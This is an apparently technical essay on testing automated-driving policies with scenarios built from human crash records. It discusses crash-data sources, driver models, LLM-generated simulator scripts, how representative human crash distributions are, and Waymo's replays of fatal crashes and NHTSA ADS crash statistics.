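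The tested car, as Vehicle 1, is waiting at the stop line with Vehicle 2 three seconds away, and it should stay there. If it waits, the crash sequence never begins and the policy passes. A policy that never pulls out would also pass, so the tester needs a second criterion, such as completing the turn within a set time once the road is clear. Further runs with Vehicle 2 four, six and eight seconds away would show how large a gap the policy requires.

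### When the other car has to react

If a tester has a recording of a real k3 crash, the easiest way to animate the other car is to replay its recorded path. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that the replayed motion stays realistic only while the tested car does what the original car did. Suppose the recorded Vehicle 2 braked and swerved. If the tested Vehicle 1 waits at the stop line, Vehicle 2 still swerves, even though it has nothing to avoid. If Vehicle 1 pulls out earlier than the original did, Vehicle 2 may hit it before reaching the point where its recorded braking begins, although a human driver would have braked sooner.

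The timing of the planned conflict can fail before either driver reacts. If Vehicle 1 follows a fixed timetable and the tested Vehicle 2 approaches at 30 mph instead of 35, Vehicle 2 is still 7 m from the meeting point when Vehicle 1 gets there, so the collision course becomes a near miss. The tester can restore the conflict by starting Vehicle 1 when Vehicle 2 is three seconds from the meeting point at its current speed. But this also removes the benefit of approaching slowly, which may be what a cautious policy does well.

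A reactive driver model calculates the other car's movements from the current situation. A common one, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d\* / d)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, d the distance to the car ahead, and d\* the distance the driver wants at the current speeds. With a = 3 m/s², a car travelling at half its desired speed and half its desired distance brakes at about 9 m/s², an emergency stop. The formula also applies only to a car ahead in the same lane. For k3, the tester has to decide when a car emerging from a side street starts to count as the car ahead.

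A simulated driver that follows this formula never looks away from the road. Lu and colleagues describe such rule-based models as "overly accommodating", and a policy tested with them may look safer than it would be among human drivers. Models trained on recordings of ordinary driving are more varied, but those recordings contain hardly any crashes.

Lu and colleagues therefore combine two models of how the other road users will move:

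p(next movements) ≈ (1 − γ) × p(normal) + γ × p(risky)

The switch γ is 0 until the program detects a risky situation and then becomes 1. The normal model predicts movements from ordinary driving data. To make the risky model, the program adjusts the normal model's parameters until the two cars' relative position, direction and speed resemble those in human crash data. This assumes that people get into danger with an automated car the same way they do with each other. The predictor also treats the tested car like any other road user, so its predictions could be less reliable if the policy drives unlike anyone in the training data.

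### Building representative rear-end crashes

Rear-end crashes are easier to model because both cars stay in one lane, but even they require a good deal of work. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* describes how Wu, Flannagan, Sander and Bärgman produced the 5,000 synthetic crashes that they later used in their equivalence test. They wanted the set to represent American rear-end crashes from light contact to severe impact, and no single source covered that range:

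- The US Crash Investigation Sampling System covers crashes after which at least one light vehicle needed towing. Recorders in the cars supplied the following car's speed in 408 rear-end crashes.
- A naturalistic driving study, SHRP2, put cameras and sensors in more than 3,300 American cars between 2010 and 2013. It supplied 116 rear-end crashes recorded by the striking car, but only 37 had usable information on both cars and the distance between them.
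- The German In-Depth Accident Study supplied 861 reconstructed crashes, all with injuries.

The investigated American crashes and the German ones are too severe on average. The naturalistic study includes mild crashes but few severe ones, and no impact changed the lead car's speed by more than 7.4 m/s. The German crashes in the later equivalence test probably come from the same German study. If so, the test's two data sets were not fully independent.

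The team described the lead car's speed during the last five seconds before impact with at most three straight lines. For example, a car might travel at 15 m/s for two seconds, brake at 5 m/s² for two seconds, and continue at 5 m/s for the final second. Six numbers are enough to store such a profile. The lines fitted 84% of the recorded and reconstructed speed profiles very closely, and in most of the others the speed hardly changed. The team built a statistical model from 132 American profiles and used it to generate 10,000 new ones.

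The modified Intelligent Driver Model controls how the following car's driver accelerates, and a separate model controls braking. The car ahead appears to grow as the gap closes, and the simulated driver brakes after accumulating enough evidence that it is growing faster than expected. Looking away from the road slows this accumulation. The team based the glances on recordings of normal driving and counted only the part of a glance that continues after the cars are within five seconds of colliding. In 9.2% of the crashes, both cars begin at rest and the driver behind pulls away as if the road were clear. In simulations of these crashes, the driver ignores the car ahead and accelerates at 1.8 m/s².

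The team corrected for bias in the sources by weighting the recorded crashes. If eight of ten recorded crashes are severe and two are mild, but half the crashes in a reference distribution are mild, each mild crash gets a weight of 2.5 and each severe one 0.625. This kind of weighting fails when the reference includes a kind of crash that is missing from the data. The team's method instead takes each case drawn from the reference and divides a weight of one among the recorded crashes most similar to it.

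The weighting raised the correlation between the two cars' starting speeds in the combined data from 0.53 to 0.78. In 15% of the unweighted cases, the following car was travelling at exactly 50 km/h, probably because the people reconstructing the crashes assumed that it was driving at the speed limit. Vehicle 2's speed in the k3 scenario above is based on the same assumption.

Finally, the team simulated combinations of speeds, distances and driver behaviour. It kept only the simulations in which the cars collided within 0.2 seconds of the five-second mark, then weighted the resulting 5,000 crashes to match the reference distributions again.

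Two of the 61 statistical comparisons with the reference data showed a significant difference at the 5% level. About three would be expected by chance, but the team traced these two to the modified Intelligent Driver Model, which can't accelerate as aggressively as some real drivers. As a result, too few synthetic crashes began with the cars close together. The gap between the synthetic and reference curves for starting distance was 0.50 among crashes in which both cars started at rest, which made up about 16% of the total.

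Most of the other comparisons are weak evidence because the weights were chosen to make those same distributions agree. The lead car's change in speed during the impact is a better check, since the final weighting did not target it. The difference was not significant, but there were only 130 reference crashes, and the gap was 0.12, while the later equivalence test allowed only 0.05.

In the synthetic crashes, the lead driver's behaviour depends little on the car behind, so the lead car can replay a fixed speed profile while the tested system drives the following car. If the tested system drives the lead car instead, the model of the following driver can react to it. In k3, each car's behaviour depends on the other's, and one of them turns. Wu writes that the available data limited the method to motion along a single line. He also warns that reconstructed crashes may depend more on the software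 and assumptions than on what happened.

### Scripts written by language models

Other researchers have language models turn crash reports directly into simulator scripts. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this with California reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. The language model DeepSeek identified the number of other road users correctly in 96.9% of cases, their actions in 90.2% and their positions in 87.8%. The researchers corrected the errors by hand and produced 33 basic scenarios. All of them ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and 31 matched the reports. In the remaining two, the other road users acted at the wrong time.

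Varying the speeds, weather, vehicles and obstacles gave 4,373 scenarios. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of them with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Of these, 1,143 involved jerky or unnatural motion and 179 were collisions. In another 185 cases the car failed to start, which a test that checked only for collisions would miss.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) reports higher reading accuracy for GPT-4o mini, which received both the written summary and the sketch from NHTSA crash investigations. In 50 cases, the model's description of the road and surroundings always agreed with one written by people. Agreement was 97% to 98% for the vehicles' behaviour and the traffic rules involved.

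The hard part of making a scenario concrete is supplying what the crash report leaves out, and these percentages only measure how well a model extracts what the report contains. If a speed is missing, Safa and colleagues' program uses 10 m/s, which it can vary between 8 and 12 m/s. If the cars' relative direction is missing, it assumes that they are approaching each other, because this is the riskiest arrangement. Ji and colleagues start cars at 6 m/s by default. A scenario drawn from the Bayesian network is already coded, so a tester doesn't need a language model to read it, but it lacks the same values. Filling them in with the most dangerous option would change the test distribution, for instance by turning crashes with an unknown direction into head-on encounters.

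*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds each crash on a map of the place where it happened. A language model works backwards from the reported crash to generate starting positions for the cars, and the program prompts it again if a position is off the road or faces the wrong way. The simulated collision must occur within 5 m of the reported location and roughly match the reported points of impact.

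Of 100 sampled reports, 52 became working scenarios. The program rejected 17 because the site had a bridge, tunnel or similar feature that its map converter couldn't handle, 10 because information was missing, and 8 because the reported location was inconsistent. In the other 13, the simulated cars didn't collide. Such losses can distort the test distribution, since some kinds of road are lost more often than others. A scenario drawn from the network also has no location, because it describes a combination of conditions rather than a real crash, so the tester has to find or design a suitable junction.

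### Crash statistics in moving traffic

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, came closer to testing learned policies on a realistic mix of crashes. They took the shares of crash types from NHTSA's pre-crash typology and the movements before impact from reconstructed crashes in the American naturalistic study, without using a Bayesian network. Their program, CrashSim, starts with a 20-second recording of ordinary city traffic. A model that can interpret images and text considers the national shares of crash types and picks a nearby car that could plausibly cause a crash. The program then retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to guide a generator of vehicle movements.

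CrashSim produced more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. About 9% of its crashes would have to move to another category to match the real distribution over five broad categories, compared with 28% without the model that interprets the scene. Lane-change crashes were still too common because the original recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes. A tester can avoid this distortion by drawing the crash type first and then looking for a road that suits it.

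Emergency reactions made up 32% of the sequence up to and including impact in real crashes, but only 22% in CrashSim. Its simulated drivers may therefore do less than real ones to prevent a collision. Peng and colleagues leave making the surrounding traffic more reactive to future work.

The tests covered five planners, some learned and some rule-based. On a scale adjusted separately for each measure, the difference between the best and worst planners was 0.08 in ordinary traffic and 0.58 in the generated scenarios. The learned planners' main problem was more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones drove less smoothly or failed to complete their routes. One planner trained to imitate human driving often responded late or not at all when the car ahead slowed down.

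### What the policy sees

All five planners received two seconds of motion history at each step, which gave them the other cars' positions without any need for detection. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular systems, which separate perception from planning, from end-to-end systems, which act directly on sensor data. A tester can feed positions straight into the planner of a modular system. An end-to-end policy needs camera images and, if the car uses lidar, simulated reflections of its laser pulses. Even for a modular system, a test that skips perception can't show whether the car would have detected the danger.

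Realistic sensor data require many details that the k3 draw doesn't contain, including the height of the sun, the intensity of rain, reflections from the road and the colour of Vehicle 1. Filling these in with default values can remove hard cases without anyone noticing. Safa and colleagues' program sets "daytime" to noon, so its cameras would never face a low sun. Ji and colleagues vary the sun's position and the visibility, and 73.7% of Autoware's collisions in their tests happened in rain or fog. But their rainy and foggy scenarios also have more slippery roads, so this figure doesn't separate collisions caused by poor perception from those caused by braking too late for the available grip. Judging whether 73.7% is high also requires knowing what share of all test drives took place in rain or fog.

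Differences between rendered and real images can make a policy look safer or less safe in simulation than it is on the road. In the dry k3 scenario, the policy has 1.9 seconds to begin braking. If it recognises the turning car after 1.0 second in a clean rendered image but needs 2.2 seconds against a real low sun, it passes in the simulator and fails on the road. An unnatural texture could also confuse a policy that would have recognised a real car. Lu and colleagues point out that photorealistic images don't make the other drivers realistic, because a perfectly rendered car can still follow a path that ignores the tested vehicle.

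A tester can measure the difference by recording a drive on a test track, rebuilding it in the simulator and giving the policy both sets of sensor data. It is more useful to compare when the policy detects the other car and begins to brake than how similar the images look to people. A delay of 0.1 seconds would matter little in the dry k3 scenario, but in the wet version it would use up a tenth of the time available.

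## Of what is a human crash distribution representative?

Even if the crash records were complete, the network reproduced them exactly, and the simulator were perfectly realistic, the test scenarios would have the same mix of situations as human drivers' crashes. A learned policy might fail in a quite different mix, because situations that are easy for people can be hard for it, and vice versa.

### Three distributions

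Divide driving into kinds of situation and write x for one of them, such as meeting an oncoming car that turns left. Let p(x) be the share of all encounters that are of this kind, including those that end harmlessly. This is the exposure distribution. Let h(x) be the probability that a human driver crashes in such an encounter, and a(x) the probability that the policy does. The overall crash probabilities per encounter are then

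H = Σ p(x) h(x) for people and A = Σ p(x) a(x) for the policy.

Engineers have long used sums like these to measure software reliability. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the idea to chatbots and compares them with automated vehicles. The frequencies have to come from the intended use, and Zhao warns that a test with different frequencies can give a biased estimate.

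Dividing each term by its total gives the other two distributions:

- human crash distribution: p(x) h(x) / H
- policy failure distribution: p(x) a(x) / A

When we divide the second by the first, the exposure cancels out:

policy's share / human share = [a(x) / h(x)] / [A / H]

The two distributions agree only if a(x)/h(x) is the same in every situation, though the ratio doesn't have to be 1. If a policy had a tenth of the human crash probability in every situation, human crashes would represent its failures perfectly. Another policy could crash exactly as often as people do, but in completely different situations.

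There are good reasons to doubt that the ratio is constant. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of the crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. The researchers assumed that self-driving cars would prevent these crashes but might have the rest if they took the same risks as people. If they had all of the rest, the ratio would be 0 for about a third of crashes and 1 for the others, and each remaining kind's share of the total would rise by about half.

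Better perception may not help much. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested the learned policy DiffusionDrive in simulated encounters with dangerous road users. The policy had detected the other road user in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision. It mostly coped with stationary obstacles but crashed in more than half of the frontal encounters. Its crash probability therefore depended heavily on the situation, even when it had detected the danger.

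### A road closed by an officer

The invented figures below are for 100 million miles of driving by people and 100 million by a policy.

| Situation | Encounters | Human crashes | Policy crashes | a(x)/h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns left | 1,000,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Following traffic | 5,000,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Road closed by an officer | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | undefined |
| **Total** | **6,010,000** | **100** | **25** | **0.25** |

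People easily understand an officer who waves them away from a road. The policy crashes in one of every 1,000 such encounters, compared with one in 200,000 left turns. Human crashes are therefore split 50/50/0 among the three situations, with officer encounters last, and the policy's are split 20/40/40.

A tester who draws from human crashes runs half of the tests on left turns and half on following traffic. If the tests measure the two ratios correctly, the result is

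0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The suite's estimate of the policy's crashes is 15% of the human total, but the true figure is 25%. The missing ten percentage points are crashes on closed roads, which the suite doesn't cover. These crashes can only add to the policy's total, so the suite's estimate is a lower limit.

The ratios are hard to measure because rerunning human crashes with the policy driving misses any crashes the policy would have in encounters that people handle safely. Rerunning the 50 human left-turn crashes will produce five crashes only if all of the policy's crashes happen in encounters where a person would have crashed too. If they all happen in left turns that people complete without trouble, the rerun will produce none.

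Rerunning crashes also can't show that a policy is worse than people. The human driver crashed in every recorded case, so at worst the policy can crash in every case too. A policy with 200 left-turn crashes per 100 million miles would fail at most all 50 tests, the same number as the human drivers.

### When there is nothing to reweight

Even if testers learned that closed roads caused 40% of the policy's crashes, they couldn't correct the suite by giving some crash records more weight, because there are no records of crashes on closed roads. Statisticians call this missing support, meaning that the test distribution gives zero probability to something that happens on the road.

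A handful of records is not much better. Suppose that in ten billion miles people had one closed-road crash and 10,000 crashes of the other two kinds. A sample of 39,850 crashes, the size Song and colleagues used, would contain about four closed-road crashes. To make closed roads 40% of a suite of 1,000 tests, the tester would have to use each of the four about a hundred times. If all four happened on dry roads in daylight, all 400 tests would have those same conditions.

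Situations can also be missing because researchers removed them. The intersection data, for instance, contain no work zones and few pedestrians. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two learned policies in 100 simulated scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers and road users hidden from view. The policies had driving scores of 94.70 and 85.07 on an earlier benchmark, but 39.95 and 41.00 in the new scenarios, even though the simulated towns were part of their training data. The scenarios were meant to be challenging, so the scores don't show how often the policies would fail in ordinary traffic. But a tester who relied on the intersection network would not have run these scenarios.

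People do crash in work zones, so testers can put those records back. They need another source for closed roads, which are rare in ordinary driving. Of 1,000 encounters drawn from the exposure distribution in the example, fewer than two would involve a closed road, and the chance of seeing the policy crash there would be about 0.2%. If the tester split the 1,000 tests equally among the three situations, the chance would be 28%.

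*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) derives the general rule that testing by scenario finds failures sooner than driving ordinary miles when the policy fails in a kind of situation that is rare on the road, unless the tester has to spread the tests over many other kinds. With 100 kinds of situation instead of three, closed roads would get ten tests, and the chance of seeing a crash would fall to 1%. The tester therefore needs some reason to suspect closed roads beforehand.

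### The case for human crashes

The best argument for using human crashes is that the policy will share the road with people. In a k3 crash, replacing the driver on the main road with software doesn't stop the other driver from pulling out of the side street. Crash records show which mistakes other drivers make and which of those led to a collision that the responding driver failed to prevent.

The IIHS study also supports the argument by Song and colleagues that a replacement for human drivers should handle the situations they fail to handle, since two thirds of the crashes could still happen if automated cars made the same decisions as people. The study's example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The system at first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. Misjudging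 what another road user will do is also a common human error.

Human crashes are the right starting point for estimating how many existing crashes a new system would prevent. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues) describes how to make such estimates. The tester simulates the same cases with and without the system and compares the results. The cases without the system, called the baseline, have to represent the existing crashes being studied.

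In the closed-road example, if human drivers would also have had all 15 of the policy's crashes in left turns and following traffic, the policy prevents 85 of the 100 human crashes. A test suite drawn from those 100 crashes would measure that reduction, but it would leave out the policy's ten new crashes, which lower the net reduction to 75.

Drawing scenarios from crashes also saves a great deal of computing. Wimmer and colleagues describe a study that tested a pedestrian protection system by simulating crossings, whether or not they ended in an accident. The study needed 18 million crossings without the system and 100 million with it to detect significant differences. The policy in the example crashes about once in 240,000 encounters, so most simulations of ordinary driving would end without a crash.

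### The case against

Records of human crashes don't show failures that only a learned policy would cause. Wimmer and colleagues point out that testers can use collision cases to check whether a system acts when it should, but need cases without a collision to check whether it acts when it shouldn't. For example, a policy that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on an empty road could still pass every test in which braking is the right response.

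Some failures don't cause a crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ran eight autopilots in a simulator, and three failed to move in some lane-change tests. Others took a different route than the one assigned. The study also found safety failures in cases that were not among the most critical, which it calls irrational safety failures. If a policy fails in easy cases but copes with harder ones, the difficulty of a situation for people is a poor guide to where the policy will fail.

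The policy can also change how often situations arise. The formulas above use the same p(x) for both drivers, but other people react to what a car does. Suppose human drivers brake hard for no good reason 1,000 times in 100 million miles, and the car behind hits them in one case out of 100. That makes ten crashes. If the policy brakes this way 3,000 times, it will have 30, although the drivers behind are no worse than before. With separate exposures for the policy and for people, the comparison becomes

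policy's share / human share = [p_policy(x) / p_human(x)] × [a(x) / h(x)] × constant.

A policy that approaches junctions slowly may change the first factor in its favour. To find out whether it does, the tester also has to simulate the surrounding traffic. Wimmer and colleagues rule this out for unmodified replays of real cases.

Both factors depend on the particular policy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gave six learned policies the same recorded scenes with a pedestrian hazard and examined the paths they planned. DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance a human driver did, so its plans almost never reached the pedestrian. SimLingo planned to cover more than twice the human driver's distance, and two others planned to drive about as far as a person without yielding. Because the plans differed this much, a single distribution of failures could not describe all six policies.

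A policy's failure distribution may also change when the policy is updated. Suppose new software in the example removes all ten crashes on closed roads but doubles the crashes in following traffic from 10 to 20. The total is still 25, but the policy failure distribution changes from 20/40/40 to 20/80/0. The suite of human crashes would now put the policy at 25% of the human total instead of 15%, so the update would appear to make the policy much less safe.

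*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the version of the software that the claim is about. It says data from earlier versions are unlikely to be usable for machine-learned components, because engineers can't explain well enough what has changed. Evidence can also become less relevant when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that keeps driving in the same city while the seasons change, and proposes a cautious statistical way to keep using the older evidence.

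### What a tester can still claim

A tester can use human crashes to estimate how many crashes of the recorded kinds a policy would prevent, provided the simulated details and the other drivers are realistic. Handling these crash scenarios is also a reasonable minimum requirement, because a policy that keeps hitting cars that pull out of side streets has a problem that will come up on real roads.

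The suite does not measure the policy's overall crash rate, and it can't be relied on to find the policy's worst situations. These objections are weaker for an emergency braking system that acts only in the last second before an impact. A person still does most of the driving, so most of the crashes the system could affect will be the kinds that human drivers have. A policy that drives the whole trip has far more opportunities to create new kinds of crash.

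Engineers can also use human crashes to find faults without claiming that the tests are representative. In that case, the number of faults they find is a poor measure of safety. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

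### Uneven failure rates within a cell

So far, a(x) has been a single number for each kind of situation, or cell. But the policy may fail much more often in some left turns than in others. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a rule for how finely to divide situations. His main example is obstacle detection for automated trains. He lists what can occur along a track, divides the possibilities into classes and gives each class a probability. Under his uniformity hypothesis, testers should keep dividing the classes until samples from the same class are likely to have equal failure rates.

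The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where the requirement was stricter. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs homogeneous if the program fails on all of them or on none, so testing one input gives the result for the whole class. Wiesbrock requires only an even failure rate across the class, because a learned system will always make some mistakes.

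One of his examples is a program that tells dogs from cats and recognises 85% of dogs. He also supposes that a third of dogs are black. If the program recognises 95% of the other dogs but only 65% of the black ones, the average is still 85%. But if half the dogs in a tester's pictures are black, the tester will measure 80%, even with the right numbers of dogs and cats. "Dog" is too coarse a class for this program, and the tester should split it by colour.

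The same thing can happen in a cell built from police variables. Write v for the details that the variables leave open, such as the colour of the other car or the exact width of a gap. The policy's failure rate in the cell is

a(x) = Σ P(v | x) a(x, v),

where P(v | x) is how often each set of details occurs on the road. A tester who fills in the details some other way will generally get a different answer, unless a(x, v) is the same for all of them. That is the uniformity hypothesis.

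In the closed-road example, the policy has five crashes in a million left turns. Suppose four of them happen in the 2% of encounters in which the turning car's paint resembles the road behind it, and that the resemblance makes no difference to human drivers. If the simulator always uses a red car, the tester will measure about one crash per million, a fifth of the true rate. If half of the simulated cars have paint that resembles the road, the tester will measure about 100 per million, 20 times the true rate. Both suites match the police variables perfectly.

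Police variables mostly describe what matters in human crashes or what an officer can easily note down, so there is little reason to expect a learned policy to behave evenly within each cell they define. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that autopilots, particularly those based on AI, can be sensitive to small changes in a test. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) varied a single detail, the width of the gap between two parked cars, and measured how likely each of two driving agents was to attempt the gap. An officer at a crash wouldn't normally measure such a gap, and if the car didn't attempt it, there would be no crash to record.

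Dividing the cells further also quickly leaves few records in each. Adding three details with five values each would leave about twelve k3 crashes per cell, and the police files would have to contain those details. A tester can vary these details in the simulator to see whether the failure rate changes, but needs other data, such as recordings of ordinary traffic, to know how often each value occurs.

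Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly possible to refine classes this far systematically. He recommends making them as fine as is practical, because even a rough statistical model is better than none, and his experiments with a simple example support this. That is sensible advice for details a tester already suspects. But testers won't split the cell by the colour of the paint if they haven't thought of it, so for unsuspected details like this, Hamlet and Taylor's objection still applies that a division of the inputs is "no better than the information that defines its subdomains".

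## Do automated vehicles fail where human drivers do?

One way to test whether automated vehicles fail where human drivers do is to simulate them in crashes that people have had. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did this in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, using crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was already running driverless taxis.

### Replaying fatal crashes

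Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Waymo obtained records for 92 of them, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing who would use the results or why. The Waymo team then considered only light vehicles for replacement and excluded places where the taxis did not drive, including roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes.

In 52 simulations, Waymo's system replaced the initiator, the driver whose surprising action started the conflict. In another 39, it replaced the responder. The simulator timed the system's approach so that it would meet the other road user where the original driver had, but the system set its own speed and obeyed the traffic lights.

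| Waymo's role | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Similar collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three similar collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* describes what Waymo's system did in the place of each driver in one crash. The driver who initiated the crash had sped through a red light. In that driver's place, the system kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. In the other driver's place, it had a green light but predicted that the speeding car would not stop, so it slowed down until the car had passed.

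The system avoided a crash in all 52 cases where it took the initiating role, which shows that it does not repeat the mistakes that killed people in Chandler. This reveals little about the system's own mistakes, because once the car stops at a red light, for example, the rest of the test is ordinary driving. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such situations, the result would only show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 5.6% of them (0.944⁵² ≈ 0.05).

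The suite can also reveal few further faults in this system. Seven of the 91 simulations ended in a collision, and the system could do little about the three in which it was hit from behind. If a software update halved the rate of the other four, a new suite of the same size would contain two such collisions on average. But without any improvement, it would still contain two or fewer about 24% of the time. To detect the improvement, a tester would need many more cases or many variations of the difficult ones.

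Waymo employees ran the study with the company's own software and simulator, so outsiders can't repeat it. The outside reconstructions reduce the risk that the company shaped the crashes to suit its system, but they aren't a check on the simulator. The team gave every simulated module a delay as long as the slowest 5% of its real delays, which works against the system. It also warned that a single replay based on police records can't capture how much the system's performance might vary.

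### An attentive driver for comparison

Some of the original drivers in Chandler were impaired, so doing better than them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore compared the system with a simulated driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. They call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and point out that no real driver is so consistent.

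Waymo's system drives until a conflict requires emergency action, and the model then takes over. The model's reaction time, which is based on recordings of real drivers, depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up. It brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and may also swerve to either side. Both drivers approach at the speed Waymo's system chose, so the comparison covers only the emergency reaction.

Excluding the three strikes from behind, Waymo's system was the responder in 36 simulations. In 20 of these, it avoided the collision by acting early, without hard braking or swerving. In the other 16, it avoided 12 collisions and the reference model avoided 10. The system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury in those 16 by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference model.

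Waymo's system and the model had different collision outcomes in only two cases, and the system avoided the collision in both. If the two drivers were equally good and each of these cases could have gone either way, both would favour the system one time in four. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the system had the lower risk in all six cases in which at least one of the drivers crashed.

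All six collisions involved another road user turning left across the tested car's path. Four turned from the oncoming direction, as in types j2 and j3, and two came from the side, as in k3. These three types were also the most frequent in the fatal-crash query to the network. Among situations that kill people, the system's remaining collisions therefore occurred in a kind that is also hard for human drivers. In three of the six, the attentive model did not begin to brake or swerve before the impact. This supports using human crashes to choose tests for a responding driver, though the study could not find failures outside the range of fatal situations.

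Both studies tested the whole system, from simulated sensors through perception to planning, so the results can't show how much of the performance came from learned models and how much from programmed rules.

### What happens on the road

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an ADS. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) classifies 1,493 of these crashes, from July 2021 to June 2025. The ADS had been active at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash. The table compares the 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with the human drivers' intersection crashes that Song and colleagues used to build their network.

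| Kind of crash | ADS vehicles | Human drivers at intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Rear end | 31% | 39.1% |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 21% | 5.1% |
| Backing and other | 20% | 3.5% |
| Single vehicle, forward impact | 10% | Excluded |
| Straight crossing paths | 4% | 15.9% |
| Turn across path | 3% | 18.6% |
| Turn into path | 2% | 17.2% |

Crossing and turning crashes make up 9% of the ADS column and 52% of the human one. The columns count different things, so this difference doesn't show that automated vehicles have solved the problem of driving through intersections.

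The human column contains only two-vehicle crashes at intersections, while the ADS column covers all locations. A crash in which a driver reverses out of a parking space into a waiting automated taxi can appear only in the ADS column. Counting only rear-end, same-direction, crossing and turning crashes in both columns narrows the gap slightly, to 15% against 54%, but many of the remaining ADS crashes happened away from intersections.

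The reporting threshold matters more, because the human crashes come from police reports, while companies have to tell NHTSA about many minor contacts that nobody would report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that only 22% of the crashes reported for highly automated vehicles were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to NHTSA's 1,437 crashes, and every crossing or turning crash was among the serious ones, crossing and turning crashes would make up 9 / 22, or 41%, of the police-reportable total. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the reporting threshold alone could account for most of the gap.

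The vehicles are also used differently. Many of the ADS vehicles were taxis, which often stop at the kerb. In 24% of the same-direction sideswipes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car, the car was picking up a passenger. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes two crashes from the same data in which a passenger opened a door into passing traffic. The passenger's action started these crashes, though a better driving policy might choose a safer place to stop.

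Espeland also shows what automated vehicles hit in the 106 single-vehicle forward impacts with no safety driver on board. Fallen debris accounted for 17%, speed bumps and other contact with the underside for 13%, chains, cables and ropes for 12%, and automatic gate arms for 10%. The network of two-vehicle intersection crashes contains none of these situations. The figures don't show that people handle them better, since drivers who scrape a chain in a car park rarely report it. NHTSA makes no safety claims based on these figures.

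### Who runs into whom

Which vehicle struck the other is easier to interpret than the mix of crash types. ADS vehicles struck the other vehicle in 3% of the 446 rear-end crashes and were struck in the other 97%. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers who crash only with each other do the striking in half of those crashes. ADS vehicles also did the striking in only 6% of the same-direction sideswipes.

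A vehicle hit from behind may be partly to blame if it stopped for no good reason. Among the driverless cars hit from behind, 78% had already stopped, 13% were moving at a lower constant speed and 9% were slowing down. These categories don't show whether a stopped car had been waiting at a red light for a minute or had just braked hard for a shadow.

Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of driverless crashes, picked out those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. If Waymo's cars often provoked rear-end crashes by braking without reason, other safety advantages must have more than made up for it.

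The two rear-end figures are direct evidence that the ratio of the policy's failure probability to human drivers' isn't constant. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers rear-end other vehicles 100 times and are rear-ended 100 times. At Waymo's rates, its cars would rear-end others 9 times and be rear-ended 60 times over the same distance. The striking role therefore accounts for 13% of Waymo's rear-end crashes, compared with half of human drivers'. A tester who runs every human rear-end crash once in each role gives the striking role half the tests, well above its share of Waymo's rear-end crashes.

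That 13% is higher than the 3% in NHTSA's data, which include minor contacts and other companies' vehicles. One possible reason is that vehicles waiting at a light are often bumped gently from behind, and these bumps are rarely serious enough for a police report.

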